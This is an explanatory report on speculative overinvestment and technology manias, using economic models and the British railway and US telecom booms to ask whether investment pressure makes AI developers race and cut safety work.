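# Speculative overinvestment in transformative technologies and its effect on the AI race

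## What is speculative overinvestment, and when does it become a race?

Speculative overinvestment is spending more on a new technology than is best for society, in the hope of a large but uncertain profit. Railways, electric lighting, radio and the internet all had booms that looked like this, and economists now argue over whether artificial intelligence (AI) is having another. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) of the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. Much of the worry about this spending concerns ordinary financial loss, but some concerns speed. If several firms each spend heavily to reach a dominant position before the others, they may develop a dangerous technology faster, and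 with less care, than any of them would choose to alone.

### Good technologies and bad investments

Most of these technologies are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the term in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* to describe steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors. Part of their definition is that improvements in the technology make research more productive in the industries that use it. This benefits the economy, but much of the gain goes to other firms rather than to whoever paid for the technology.

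A mania is a period in which investment and asset prices in a new technology rise far faster than its revenue and later fall sharply. The buyers may or may not have been foolish. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970. They use the word "bubble" only for booms and busts that came with a rush of novice investors and a popular story about how the technology would make money. Many important technologies, including polyester and the laser, had no boom and bust.

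Overinvestment is spending past the point that gives society the largest benefit net of cost. Overbuilding is creating more physical capacity than customers will use at a price that covers its cost. People often use all these words for the same event, and the events do overlap, but one can happen without another.

Radio succeeded while its investors lost. By Goldfarb and Kirsch's figures, a share in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading American manufacturer and broadcaster, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Even with dividends counted, the price did not regain its 1929 level until the 1960s, by which time the company made most of its money from television. (The Depression sank nearly every share, so radio enthusiasm can't take all the blame.)

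Share prices can also be too high even when firms have not built excess capacity. In February 2000 the stock market valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, although its revenue for all of 1999 was what Toys "R" Us took in a single day. It shut in March 2001. Its shareholders had overpaid because they relied on a forecast of customers that proved wrong. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes this kind of financial bubble from a bubble in the real economy, where firms rush to be first to build a network and end up with far more of it than anyone needs. It notes that the two usually occur together.

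One reason investors lose money on useful technologies is that they overestimate how much of the value they can keep. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, found that American producers captured only a minute fraction of the social returns from technological advance between 1948 and 2001. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of an earlier version of that work, puts the fraction at about 2.2% and applies it to the dot-com years. If technology firms could have kept 90% of the gains from faster productivity growth after 1995, that would have justified a $6 trillion rise in their value, close to the actual rise by 2000. At the historical rate of capture, the justified rise was about $400 billion.

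The 2.2% is an average over half a century and many industries, most of them easy to imitate, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the value a firm with a lasting lead would keep. It does show why a lead matters so much to investors, since most of the value goes to customers when nothing holds off imitators.

### Building before anyone knows the demand

The payoff from a general-purpose technology is large, distant and hard to estimate, and firms have to build much of the capacity before they know how large it will be. Barbarino and Jovanovic (2004) modeled this problem in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* and fitted the model to American telecoms. In the model, customers will pay a known price for each unit of capacity until the market is full, but nobody knows how big the market is. Firms add capacity that they cannot turn back into cash. As long as everything sells, they learn only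 that the market is at least as big as what they have built.

What happens next depends on how big investors believe the market can get. Barbarino and Jovanovic assume a spread of possible sizes with a very long upper tail. The chance that a market which has absorbed capacity *k* will also absorb a further *n* is then (*k* / (*k* + *n*))^ρ, where ρ measures how quickly the tail thins out. With their fitted value of 0.57, a market that has absorbed 10 units has a 67% chance of absorbing 10 more, while one that has absorbed 100 has a 95% chance. Each success therefore makes the next step look safer. Investment rises and pushes up the cost of building, which raises the value of existing capacity. Share prices climb while earnings per unit stay flat, until one step exceeds what the market can absorb and the price collapses. *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira, 1999) had already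 described the same basic problem, in which a market grows towards a limit that nobody can see until they reach it.

Barbarino and Jovanovic concluded from the fit that telecom capacity had grown too slowly. Each firm that builds reveals something about the size of the market to the others but isn't paid for that information, so firms together build too little. On this account, telecom firms ended up with too much capacity without having overinvested along the way. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions that firms are tiny and that none of them hopes to drive out the rest. *The AI investment race*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that compete for most of a market and finds investment around 50% above the efficient level.

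Investors also watch each other. *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investment in a technology of unknown quality. Each investor has only a little information about the technology, so following the crowd can be rational.

None of this makes a mania inevitable. In the early 1880s, investors in both Cleveland and London could back Charles Brush's electric arc lamps. In Cleveland, a circle of wealthy locals held the shares and rarely traded them. London had lower commissions than New York and settled trades only once a fortnight, so people could bet with money they did not have. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and the main Brush company's shares plunged in May. Goldfarb and Kirsch use this comparison to argue that access to the market matters as much as the invention. Two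 cities are thin evidence, although the technology was the same in both.

### Was the mania a mistake?

The economist Carlota Perez sees manias as one stage in a recurring sequence. In the installation period, investors pour money into new infrastructure and firms, and the period ends in a mania. A crash and a recession follow, which Perez calls the turning point. The length of the recession depends on how well governments adapt institutions to the new technology. In the deployment period that comes next, the technology and its gains spread through the wider economy. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, apply this sequence to AI and conclude that a technology can transform the economy and still attract too much capital during installation.

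Perez's sequence is useful for organising history but less so during a boom, because she drew it from a handful of revolutions that all succeeded, and investors at the time could not know that theirs would.

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, build their argument on this gap between hindsight and foresight. They assume that investors make no systematic mistakes. A new technology appears that might raise or lower productivity. A small "new economy" tries it while the large "old economy" continues as before. If the results look good enough, the old economy adopts the technology too, and cannot reverse the decision.

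At first, wide adoption is unlikely (about 2% in the simulations). If the technology disappoints, a few small firms suffer and most people's wealth is untouched, so investors ask for little compensation for the risk. Uncertainty raises the share price at this stage because profits compound, so a very good outcome adds more than an equally bad one takes away. As adoption becomes likely, everyone's wealth starts to depend on the technology. Investors can no longer spread the risk, so they pay less for the same expected profits.

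Adoption reverses the effect of uncertainty on market valuations. Let σ² be the remaining uncertainty about the productivity gain, *A* a factor that grows with the time left for the gain to compound, and γ investors' aversion to risk. If adoption is not going to happen, uncertainty adds ½*A*²σ² to the log of the market-to-book ratio. Once adoption happens, the term becomes ½(1 − 2γ)*A*²σ². With the paper's value of γ = 4, the coefficient on *A*²σ² changes from +½ to −3½.

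Good news about productivity therefore raises prices early on, and the spreading risk later lowers them. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories. In those where the technology was widely adopted, new-economy valuations on average rose and then fell for five years, while in the rest they drifted down slightly. The bubble pattern appears only in the cases that historians later call revolutions, although no investor in the model expected a fall, so a crash in the shares is poor evidence that the technology has failed. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this to AI, arguing that share prices should fall relative to earnings as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer.

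The data fit the model reasonably well. Between 1997 and 2002 the tendency of Nasdaq shares to move with the wider market doubled, as the model predicts, and American railway shares behaved similarly in the 1850s. This shows that a mania could be rational but doesn't establish that the historical ones were. Goldfarb and Kirsch object that rational accounts cannot explain why an influx of novices makes such episodes more likely, and that with enough uncertainty someone can justify any price. The model is also of limited use for understanding a race, because no firm in it is trying to take the market from another.

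### When investment becomes a race

A developer is racing when it moves faster than it would if its rivals were not also moving. Investment tends to turn into a race when firms are in what economists call a contest, where one or a few winners are expected to take nearly all the profit, early spending raises a firm's chance of winning, and the losers cannot get their money back.

Suppose two firms want a market worth 100 to whoever wins it. Each can spend 10 or 30, and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. A firm's expected profit is then:

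| | Rival spends 10 | Rival spends 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm spends 10** | 40 | 15 |
| **Firm spends 30** | 45 | 20 |

Each firm does better by spending 30, whatever its rival does. Both therefore spend 30 and expect a profit of 20 each, although each could expect 40 if both spent only 10. A firm with no rival would spend 10 and keep 90. If the two firms were sure to split the market evenly whatever they spent, they would also each spend 10. And if they could resell everything they had built at full price, the extra spending would cost them very little.

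The prize becomes speculative if, instead of a certain 100, there is a 10% chance of a market worth 1,000 and a 90% chance of nothing. For firms that care only about the average outcome, every number in the table stays the same, and so does the decision to spend 30. Nine times in ten, both firms lose everything they put in, so their spending looks irrational from the outside.

The example leaves out any benefit to society from the extra 40. If that investment brought a valuable technology forward by several years, the race might not be overinvestment.

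The AI industry plausibly meets these conditions. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) points out that a chatbot only slightly better than the others may capture a disproportionate share of users, which gives firms a reason to overinvest to stay ahead. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, describes a choice much like the one in the table, in which a large firm loses money if it overinvests but could lose its business if it falls behind.

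A mania can happen without a race. In Barbarino and Jovanovic's model, the crash happens with no prize to win, and in the London lighting boom, each of the "little Brush" companies held exclusive rights to its own territory.

### Three claims about AI

The case for treating speculation in AI as a safety problem rests on three linked claims:

1. Investors are paying for a small chance that one company will dominate.
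2. This money makes AI developers race harder.
3. Racing cuts safety spending, which here includes the staff, computing power and time that go into making a system less likely to cause harm, as well as money.

Each of these claims could be true without the next. Investors might pay a high price for dominance even when a company has no rivals left. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company was roughly in that position after the US Supreme Court upheld its broad patent claims and shut out other inventors. The claim that investors are paying for dominance is also easy to confuse with the weaker claim that they are betting on a boom. Wachter and Wachter model AI spending as a bet on a rare boom in productivity, and an investor can make that bet without caring which company wins.

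Developers might also race for reasons that have little to do with investors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two powers race because they fear coming second militarily and politically. In that case, a change in the cost of capital might change the pace of the race without removing the motive.

The link from racing to reduced safety is the most contested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual argument. In this account, one company cuts testing to release sooner, others feel pressure to do the same, and all end up doing less safety work than they wanted without improving their competitive position. But customers may care about safety too. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition among firms that build on a shared AI provider pushes them to invest more in safety, even though it reduces the profits that fund this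 investment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts a similar effect for many ordinary accidents, where safety is hard to separate from product quality, but suggests this is much less likely for research into catastrophic risks.

Racing could raise the risk of disaster even if companies keep devoting the same share of their computing power to safety, because it leaves less time for safety research to catch up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative scenario in which each company's share is fixed at 5%. Three racing companies get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, that stretch takes 69 months and the chance is 4%. These figures are not forecasts.

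## How much did earlier manias build, and how did rivalry drive them?

People most often compare AI with the British railway mania of the 1840s and the American telecom build-out of 1996 to 2000. In both, private firms sank money into networks that they could not turn back into cash, and they built partly because other firms were building. At their peaks, railways took about six times as large a share of the economy as telecoms did, but published comparisons often obscure this difference by mixing different measures.

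### How large was the railway mania?

Britain had 2,044 miles of railway in service in 1843 and 7,336 in 1852. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, brings together estimates of what the companies spent and the mileage that Parliament authorised. As shares of gross domestic product (GDP), his figures come to:

| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment | All investment in Britain |
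|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 5.2% | 11.9% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| 1848 | 371 | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Spending peaked a year after authorisations did, because a railway company usually needed about a year to start work and several more to finish. In 1847 the companies spent £43.9 million, more than twice what Britain spent on its military. From 1845 to 1850 they spent £158 million, more than a quarter of one year's GDP. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) uses an older series that puts the 1847 peak at 6.7% of GDP, which is roughly consistent with these figures.

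The figures in the table's last column are easier to misread. In its discussion of Britain's railway mania, The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts and trillion-dollar tech valuations come crashing* (2025) reports that investment rose from 5% to 13% of GDP between 1844 and 1847. Those figures roughly match total investment in the economy, not investment in railways alone. Comparing the 13% with one year's spending on a single modern technology therefore makes the railway mania look nearly twice as big as it was. The same article puts railway investment in the 1840s at 15–20% of GDP, which only makes sense as a total over several years.

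Railways did, however, account for about two-thirds of the £58 million rise in Britain's annual investment between 1844 and 1847. Investors in 1845 couldn't have drawn up this table, because nobody yet measured GDP.

### Buying a railway with a small deposit

Private individuals supplied practically all of this capital. In other countries, including the United States, governments helped to pay for railways.

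Most of the new British companies issued partly paid shares. A buyer put down a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments, known as calls, which the company demanded as construction went on. Campbell (2010), in *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*, argues that this had much the same effect as buying with borrowed money.

Suppose a share costs £20 in all, and the buyer has paid a £2 deposit. If investors come to believe that a fully paid share will be worth £22, a rise of 10%, the partly paid share goes from £2 to £4 and the buyer has doubled the money. If they come to believe it will be worth £18, the deposit is gone. (This ignores interest on the money still owed.)

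Campbell checked whether the market priced shares this way by comparing different shares in the same company. In 1843 the Great Western Railway had some shares on which holders had paid £65 out of £100, and others on which they had paid in full. The gap between the two prices changed over the years, but once Campbell added the money still owed to the price of the partly paid shares, the two prices moved closely together.

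Someone who subscribed to a new railway in 1845 and sold on the first day of trading made 107% on average, but Campbell estimates that the gain would have been about 7% if buyers had needed to pay in full at the start. Some holders treated later calls for payment as optional and let the company take back the shares. If everyone had that choice, the estimated 7% gain becomes a loss of about 6%, because part of the price was for the right to give up the shares instead of paying the rest.

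By the end of 1845, 186 new railway companies had listed on the London Stock Exchange. Their shareholders had committed £158 million and paid £15.6 million of it, enough to finance 18 or 19 of the companies in full. Campbell (2013) concludes in *Deriving the railway mania* that partly paid shares amplified the boom by letting investors back many schemes at once. The shares also let investors delay most of their payments, since the heaviest calls for payment came between 1846 and 1848.

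Researchers still disagree about whether the investors were foolish. Campbell calculates that a new railway needed to pay a dividend of about 5.2% on its capital to justify its share price at the peak. Established railways were then paying up to 7.2%, so the new shares were not obviously too expensive. Odlyzko objects that for investors across all the lines to get the returns they hoped for, total railway revenue had to rise from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by the early 1850s, which would have been over 10% of GDP. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

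Both can be right, because each share could look reasonable beside the shares of railways already running even though the shares as a group could not pay off. Almost nobody did the calculation for the whole industry, because each promoter had to forecast traffic for only one line.

Inexperience doesn't seem to explain this. Odlyzko says most of the investors were new to the share market, which would fit Goldfarb and Kirsch's view of bubbles. But in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner searched extensive investor records and found very few people they could class as naive. Railway insiders also invested substantial sums and did no better than other experienced investors.

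### The rush to deposit plans

Railway promoters needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, and Parliament considered applications once a year. For the 1846 session, they had to deposit their plans with the government's Board of Trade by 30 November 1845. A promoter who missed the date had to wait a year, and a rival might win the route in that time.

Campbell and Turner report an estimate that 1,263 new railways tried to meet the deadline. Odlyzko puts the number that met it at about 800. The two main railway newspapers printed up to three extra supplements a week to fit the advertisements. Promoters had run out of engineers, so they woke engineering students in the middle of the night.

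In 1844 a government Railway Board compared proposed lines as parts of a national network and wanted Parliament to limit how many it approved. Parliament ignored more than a third of the board's recommendations, and the board disbanded in July 1845, just before the rush. After that, Parliament was more likely to judge each line separately and overlook whether another line would serve the same towns.

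Much of the railway mileage Parliament approved was not built. Parliament authorised 9,768 miles from 1844 to 1848, while the network grew by about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852. That suggests companies had built roughly 54% of the authorised mileage by 1852. Odlyzko gives about 60%, but that figure is based on a total of almost 12,000 miles, which appears to include the roughly 2,000 miles already open.

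The remaining 46% is an upper limit on the share that was never built, because some ideas were revived later. For example, satirists of the 1840s treated Strathfillan, a valley in the Scottish Highlands, as an absurd place for a railway, but it had two by 1894.

Rivalry therefore increased the number of planned railways more reliably than the amount of track built. Casson (2005), in *The evolution of the British railway network, 1825-1914*, goes further and argues that competition between companies did not stimulate building at all, because rival promoters often caused each other's schemes to fail. This is plausible for newcomers competing in Parliament for the same route, but it fits less well with the behaviour of companies already running trains.

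### Building to keep rivals out

Campbell and Turner liken the established railways' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, the same structure as the two-firm example in the previous section. Not expanding may have been best for all of them, but once others were expanding, a company that didn't would lose traffic.

The London to Southampton route shows how rivalry drove railway building. In 1843 the London and South Western Railway owned the whole 80-mile route, and passengers had no rail alternative for any part of it. By 1850 the Great Western had built a short extension to Basingstoke, so passengers could take the Great Western most of the way and the South Western for only the last 32 miles, a journey of just over 88 miles. Two other companies had opened longer routes. Each extension was cheap for the company that built it and diverted traffic onto its existing main line, so each made sense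 on its own.

Campbell and Turner measured this duplication across the whole country. They mapped every station and link in the 1843 and 1850 railway timetables, then removed one link at a time to see whether passengers could still complete their journeys and how much further they would have to travel. In 1843, 85% of routes faced no competition from another company's line. By 1850, this was true of 66% of the established companies' routes. If we also count alternatives owned by the same company, the share of routes with no substitute fell from 72% to 32%. So much of the duplication came from companies building substitutes for their own lines.

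The network also spread into emptier country. The established companies served 11,761 people per mile of track in 1843 and 7,013 in 1850.

Campbell and Turner find that the established railway companies would have faced more competition if they had stayed as they were in 1843 and competitors had built the other lines. Merging without building would have helped only slightly. The companies with the most to fear from competition also expanded the most. In 1850 the larger companies were earning better returns, although full profit figures exist for only 17 of them.

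This comparison assumes that somebody would have built the lines anyway. McCartney (2024) argues in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain* that the established railways started the expansion in 1843 and 1844 and carried out most of it. They paid for new lines by offering their existing shareholders the right to buy new shares. Shareholders' high returns during the boom depended on these offers, which helps explain why they supported lines that turned out to be unprofitable. McCartney calls the strategy a major managerial failure.

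The timing McCartney reports weakens the idea that an influx of newcomers forced the old companies to act. There could still have been a race, because established companies could threaten one another, as they did at Southampton. But the timing makes the effects of rivalry and easy money hard to separate. While share prices were rising, announcing a new line rewarded shareholders years before the first train ran, whether or not a competitor wanted the same route.

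The best estimate of the waste in the whole system comes from Mark Casson, who designed an alternative network that would have served Britain just before the First World War with 25–35% less track and cost. In *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, Odlyzko traces much of the excess to the 1830s and 1840s. But we can't attribute all of the excess to rivalry, because Britain was also the first country to build railways on this scale and had to learn as it went.

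### How large was the telecom build-out?

The telecom boom followed the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, which allowed local telephone, long-distance and cable companies to enter one another's markets and made the local telephone monopolies lease parts of their networks to newcomers. New carriers rushed in, and the old ones had to compete in markets where the law had previously protected them.

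Capital expenditure by publicly traded telecom service companies rose from about $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or from roughly 0.6% of GDP to 1.2%. As with railways, other figures for the boom measure different things. Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* gives $401.6 billion for 2000, nearly 4% of GDP, for spending by all American businesses on computers, software and communications equipment. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance fibre networks, which most people mean by the glut, cost on the order of $100 billion. That spending was spread over several years and equalled about 1% of one year's GDP.

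The broad figure is also a poor guide to overinvestment. Doms compared actual spending with a Federal Reserve model in which businesses buy more technology as it gets cheaper. The model explained most of the growth up to 1998. In 1999 it predicted a 14.7% rise, but spending rose 20.5%. Doms concludes that most of the boom had ordinary causes and that telecom services and internet start-ups were pockets of overinvestment within it. McCarthy, in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, likewise suggests that communications firms expected too much profit and that this drove the unsustainable surge in 2000.

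These findings conflict with Barbarino and Jovanovic's conclusion that telecom capacity had grown too slowly. This is partly because Doms judges in hindsight whether the spending paid off, while Barbarino and Jovanovic consider whether it was worthwhile as a way to find out how big the market was.

### Lending customers the money

Railway shareholders owed money to their companies, whereas telecom companies owed money to bondholders, banks and their own suppliers. Noam (2006) puts the telecom industry's accumulated debt at more than $1 trillion worldwide.

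Equipment makers lent money to carriers, so their own finances depended on how the carriers fared. In 1998 Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, agreed to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, a young carrier that connected office buildings by radio. This was circular financing, in which a supplier lends to or invests in a customer that commits to buy from it.

Such a deal gives the supplier an immediate sale and the carrier a network it could not otherwise afford. A supplier that refused to lend risked losing the order to one that would, so competition loosened credit for customers. Vendor loans are common in industries with expensive equipment, and there is nothing wrong with them if the customer can repay. But they make sales figures harder to interpret. Some of Lucent's orders existed only because Lucent was financing them, so an investor who saw its orders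 growing might overestimate demand for telephone and internet services. The supplier can also lose both the customer and the loan, as Lucent did when Winstar went bankrupt in 2001.

### The belief that traffic doubled every 100 days

Carriers justified all this building with a forecast of rapid growth in internet use. The prevailing belief was that use doubled every 100 days, according to ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Odlyzko, then a researcher at Bell Labs, found that it doubled about once a year for most of the boom.

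Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5-fold in a year and more than 300,000-fold in five years, compared with 32-fold in five years when doubling annually. A carrier that believed the faster rate could lay ten times the fibre it needed and expect to fill it within a year.

Traffic did grow about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but executives at UUNET, the internet arm of the telephone company WorldCom, kept repeating the claim in presentations for years afterwards. One was still giving talks on the theme in May 2000. Outsiders had few ways to check, because carriers did not have to publish their traffic figures. UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks, so people took its claims seriously.

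The forecast made the rivalry worse. If demand was about to grow that fast, a carrier didn't need to worry that others were building too, only that it would be late. In ComSoc's account, Kevin O'Hara, a co-founder of the fibre company Level 3, called it "an absolute gold rush" and recalled that the company was spending about $110 million a week on its network.

In Washington, DC, a local consultant recalled, each company laid fibre "next to what was put there last month", as Gerena reports in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. So many trenches were open at once that the mayor imposed a moratorium on digging.

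### How much of the fibre was in use?

Writers on the telecom glut often state that only 2.7% of the fibre was in use in 2002. The figure comes from a report that year by Yochi Dreazen in the *Wall Street Journal*, and is the share of installed fibre-optic lines. "In use" most naturally means that a carrier had "lit" the line by attaching equipment at each end to send signals through it. The rest was "dark" fibre, which lay in the ground with no equipment attached.

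The 2.7% figure measures only how much of the fibre was in use. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre that goes into it, so a sensible company lays spare strands while the ground is open. If it lays 100 strands and lights three, it is using 3% of its fibre but the whole trench. We therefore can't conclude from the 2.7% figure that 97% of the money was wasted.

It also leaves out how much traffic the lit strands carried, which could be very little. Meanwhile, engineers were learning to send many colours of light down the same strand, each carrying its own signal. This kept raising the capacity of each lit strand and reduced the need to light more, even as traffic grew.

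Published estimates also vary. Goswami estimates that 85–95% of the fibre was dark at the peak, which would leave 5–15% in use, roughly two to six times the Dreazen figure. All the estimates support the claim that carriers laid far more fibre than they needed at the time, but none is precise enough for a close comparison with spare capacity in another industry.

### Canals, electricity and cars

Britain had a canal mania in the 1790s. A canal usually faced no rival canal on its route, and many of its shareholders were local merchants and landowners who wanted cheap transport as well as dividends. The competitive threat came later, from railways. By the early 1840s Britain's canals had a total capital of £18 million, against £57 million for its railways. EconoFact cites canals as an investment that the next wave of innovation made redundant. Canals could lose most of their commercial value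 within decades, even though they could physically last for centuries.

In the American electricity boom of the 1920s, firms mostly competed to buy one another. A power company typically had a local monopoly, so few rivals strung a second set of wires down the same street. Financiers formed holding companies that bought local utilities, borrowed against them and used the money to buy more. By stacking one holding company on top of another, they could control a large system with little of their own money. By 1932 eight of these groups controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned industry. They had built up layers of debt on the same utilities, but the power stations mostly had customers.

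Early American car makers needed little capital. They assembled cars from parts bought on credit and asked dealers for cash deposits, so suppliers and customers paid for much of the expansion. More than 250 firms were making cars in 1909. Most soon disappeared, but their buildings, tools and workers could move to other uses, so they left behind nothing like a half-empty railway. Car making is therefore the weakest example of a costly race among these manias, at least until 1913, when Ford's moving assembly line made large-scale production expensive to set up.

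### Past manias compared

The scale column counts spending on the technology itself and leaves out other investment in the economy.

| Mania | Scale | Financing | Form of rivalry | Durability of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 7% of GDP at the 1847 peak; over a quarter of one year's GDP from 1845 to 1850 | Private individuals, through partly paid shares | Rush for parliamentary approval; lines built to divert or protect traffic | Many decades for track beds, bridges and tunnels |
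| American telecoms, 1996–2000 | About 1.2% of GDP in 2000; long-distance fibre about 1% of one year's GDP in total | Shares, bonds, bank debt and loans from suppliers | Entry into newly opened markets; parallel fibre on the same routes | About 15 years for telecom assets on average, by The Economist's estimate; longer for the fibre itself |
| British canals, from the 1790s | £18 million of capital by the early 1840s, about 4% of one year's GDP | Largely local shareholders | Little on most routes, until railways arrived | Very long physically, but railways took the traffic |
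| American electricity, 1920s | Eight groups controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned industry by 1932 | Layers of holding-company debt | Bidding to acquire local monopolies | Decades for power stations and lines |
| Early American cars | More than 250 makers in 1909, most of them small | Credit from parts suppliers and deposits from dealers | Many entrants with competing designs | Buildings and general tools suited to other uses |

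## What ended the earlier manias?

The British railway mania and the American telecom boom both failed because revenue could not support everything that companies had built. But railway companies kept increasing their spending for two years after their shares peaked in 1845, while orders for telecom equipment began to fall within months of the stock market's peak in March 2000. Much of this difference probably comes from whether investors could refuse to provide more money. In both cases, the famous frauds came to light only after investment had begun to fall.

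### The fall in railway shares

*Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) tracked the shares of Britain's established railways week by week. From a base of 1,000 in January 1843, the index rose to 1,717 on 8 August 1845. It lost 18% by the end of November, held steady through 1846, then slid to 734 by the end of 1850.

It is hard to isolate a trigger because so much went wrong in the autumn of 1845. Irish newspapers first reported potato blight on 11 and 12 September. By early October, according to the investment firm Winton (2018), shareholders were selling to meet calls, the instalments they still owed on their shares. In October and November the Bank of England raised its lending rate from 2.5% to 3.5%. Campbell says it did this to slow the outflow of gold to pay for imported grain, while Odlyzko thinks it also wanted to restrain railway speculation.

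All of this came after the August peak, so it cannot have started the fall in share prices, although the bad harvest and higher interest rates probably made the fall worse. The surge in new railway schemes fits the dates better. Advertisements for them rose steeply in late summer, just as share prices began to fall, and Campbell and Turner argue that investors were starting to see how much competition was coming.

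Campbell argues that investors did not see this earlier because they could forecast dividends only about two years ahead. He compared the dividend yields of railways and other companies in each of 417 weeks. On a simple comparison, railway shares looked too expensive in 80 of those weeks. They looked too expensive in none of the weeks once he allowed for how dividends actually grew over the next two years, but in 41 when he allowed for six years of growth.

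Railway dividends rose until July 1847, almost exactly two years after share prices peaked. The timing is suggestive, but Campbell had to use later dividends as a stand-in for investors' unrecorded forecasts. His results also count against Pástor and Veronesi's explanation of technology manias, at least for the railway mania. Under their theory, share prices should have been most volatile at their low in April 1850, but they were most volatile in 1845 and 1848.

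### Why companies kept building railways

More expensive credit did not stop railway construction. In the autumn of 1847 Britain had a financial panic that Odlyzko compares to the one in 2008, and many people blamed the railways for absorbing so much money. The government ended the panic by telling the Bank of England to exceed the legal limit on its lending. Railway spending fell from 6.7% of GDP in 1847 to 4.7% in 1848 in the series Campbell and Turner use, and by less in Odlyzko's figures, so most of the building continued. In its 1850 session, Parliament approved only eight miles of new track, yet companies still spent more that year than in any year before 1845.

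Companies kept building partly because shareholders had already committed themselves to paying the calls on their shares, and partly because a half-built railway is worth very little. Suppose a line will cost £1 million, and the company has spent £600,000 when it realises that the finished line will be worth only £500,000. Finishing it costs another £400,000 and produces a line worth £500,000, so the company does best to carry on, even though it will lose half of its total investment.

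The timing only weakly supports the view, common then, that calls on shareholders for capital were driving share prices down. Calls were heavy throughout 1846, yet the share index held steady. Many people also expected shares to recover if construction stopped, but by the late 1840s stopping would not have helped much, because the new lines were poor investments even once finished.

Promoters had officially forecast a profit of only about 7% of capital, and Odlyzko's figures imply that the lines returned about 2.5%. They cost about 50% more to build than planned, revenue was 30–40% below forecast, and running costs took half of revenue instead of the expected 40%. For every £100 of planned capital, the forecast implied £11.67 of revenue, with £4.67 going to running costs and £7 left as profit. If revenue was 35% lower, it came to £7.58, and running costs took half of that. This left a profit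 of £3.79 on a line that had actually cost £150.

The established railways had older and better lines alongside their newer ones, but their dividends fell from 7.3% of paid-in capital in July 1847 to 2.9% at the end of 1850. A committee of inquiry into one of them, the York and North Midland, found that the parts of its network authorised before the mania were yielding 7.0%, while those authorised in 1845 were yielding 0.6% and those from 1846 less than 0.1%. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in this company, which had originally cost £50 and once reached £120. By the end of 1849 they were at £20.

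British railway traffic kept growing, but the railways earned less per mile and per passenger. Between 1847 and 1850 the receipts of the ten largest railways rose by 44%, but their mileage rose by 110%, so receipts per mile fell by almost a third. Over the 1840s passenger numbers grew by 180% but passenger revenue grew by only 109%, a gap that Campbell and Turner attribute partly to competition.

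The accounting scandal came last. George Hudson, chairman of the York and North Midland and several other railways, had manipulated company accounts to pay higher dividends. The first real evidence appeared in 1849, nearly four years after share prices peaked and two years after spending did. It pushed prices down further, but inquiries into companies Hudson did not control found few serious problems.

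### How new telecom carriers lost their funding

Rising interest rates are a more plausible cause in the telecom case, because they came before investment began to fall. The Federal Reserve raised its target rate to 5% in June 1999 as labour markets tightened (Federal Reserve, 1999). After four more increases, it made a final half-point increase to 6.5% in May 2000 (Federal Reserve, 2000).

Most new carriers spent more than they earned, so they depended on outside money. *Financing of Publicly-Traded “New Economy” Firms in the United States* (Antoniewicz, 2001) reports that carriers with weak credit ratings raised money at an annual rate of nearly $45 billion in the first half of 2000. In the second half, their bond sales fell by 60%, share sales dried up, and banks became reluctant to lend. Antoniewicz, a Federal Reserve economist, warned in April 2001 that in the worst case these carriers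 could run out of cash in about two quarters.

Carriers with strong ratings could still borrow in late 2000, and so could equipment makers. This suggests that investors had lost faith in the new carriers in particular. By November 2000 investors demanded 12 percentage points of extra interest on risky telecom bonds, nearly seven points more than a year earlier. The Federal Reserve's rate had risen by only about one point in that time. The Fed began cutting its rate in January 2001 and had brought it back to 5% by late March, but the extra interest on telecom bonds still returned to record levels.

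It took disappointing earnings and a run of defaults to change investors' minds. Iridium, a satellite-phone company, filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, which Caslon describes as the largest collapse in the industry up to then, but weak carriers kept raising record sums for most of the following year.

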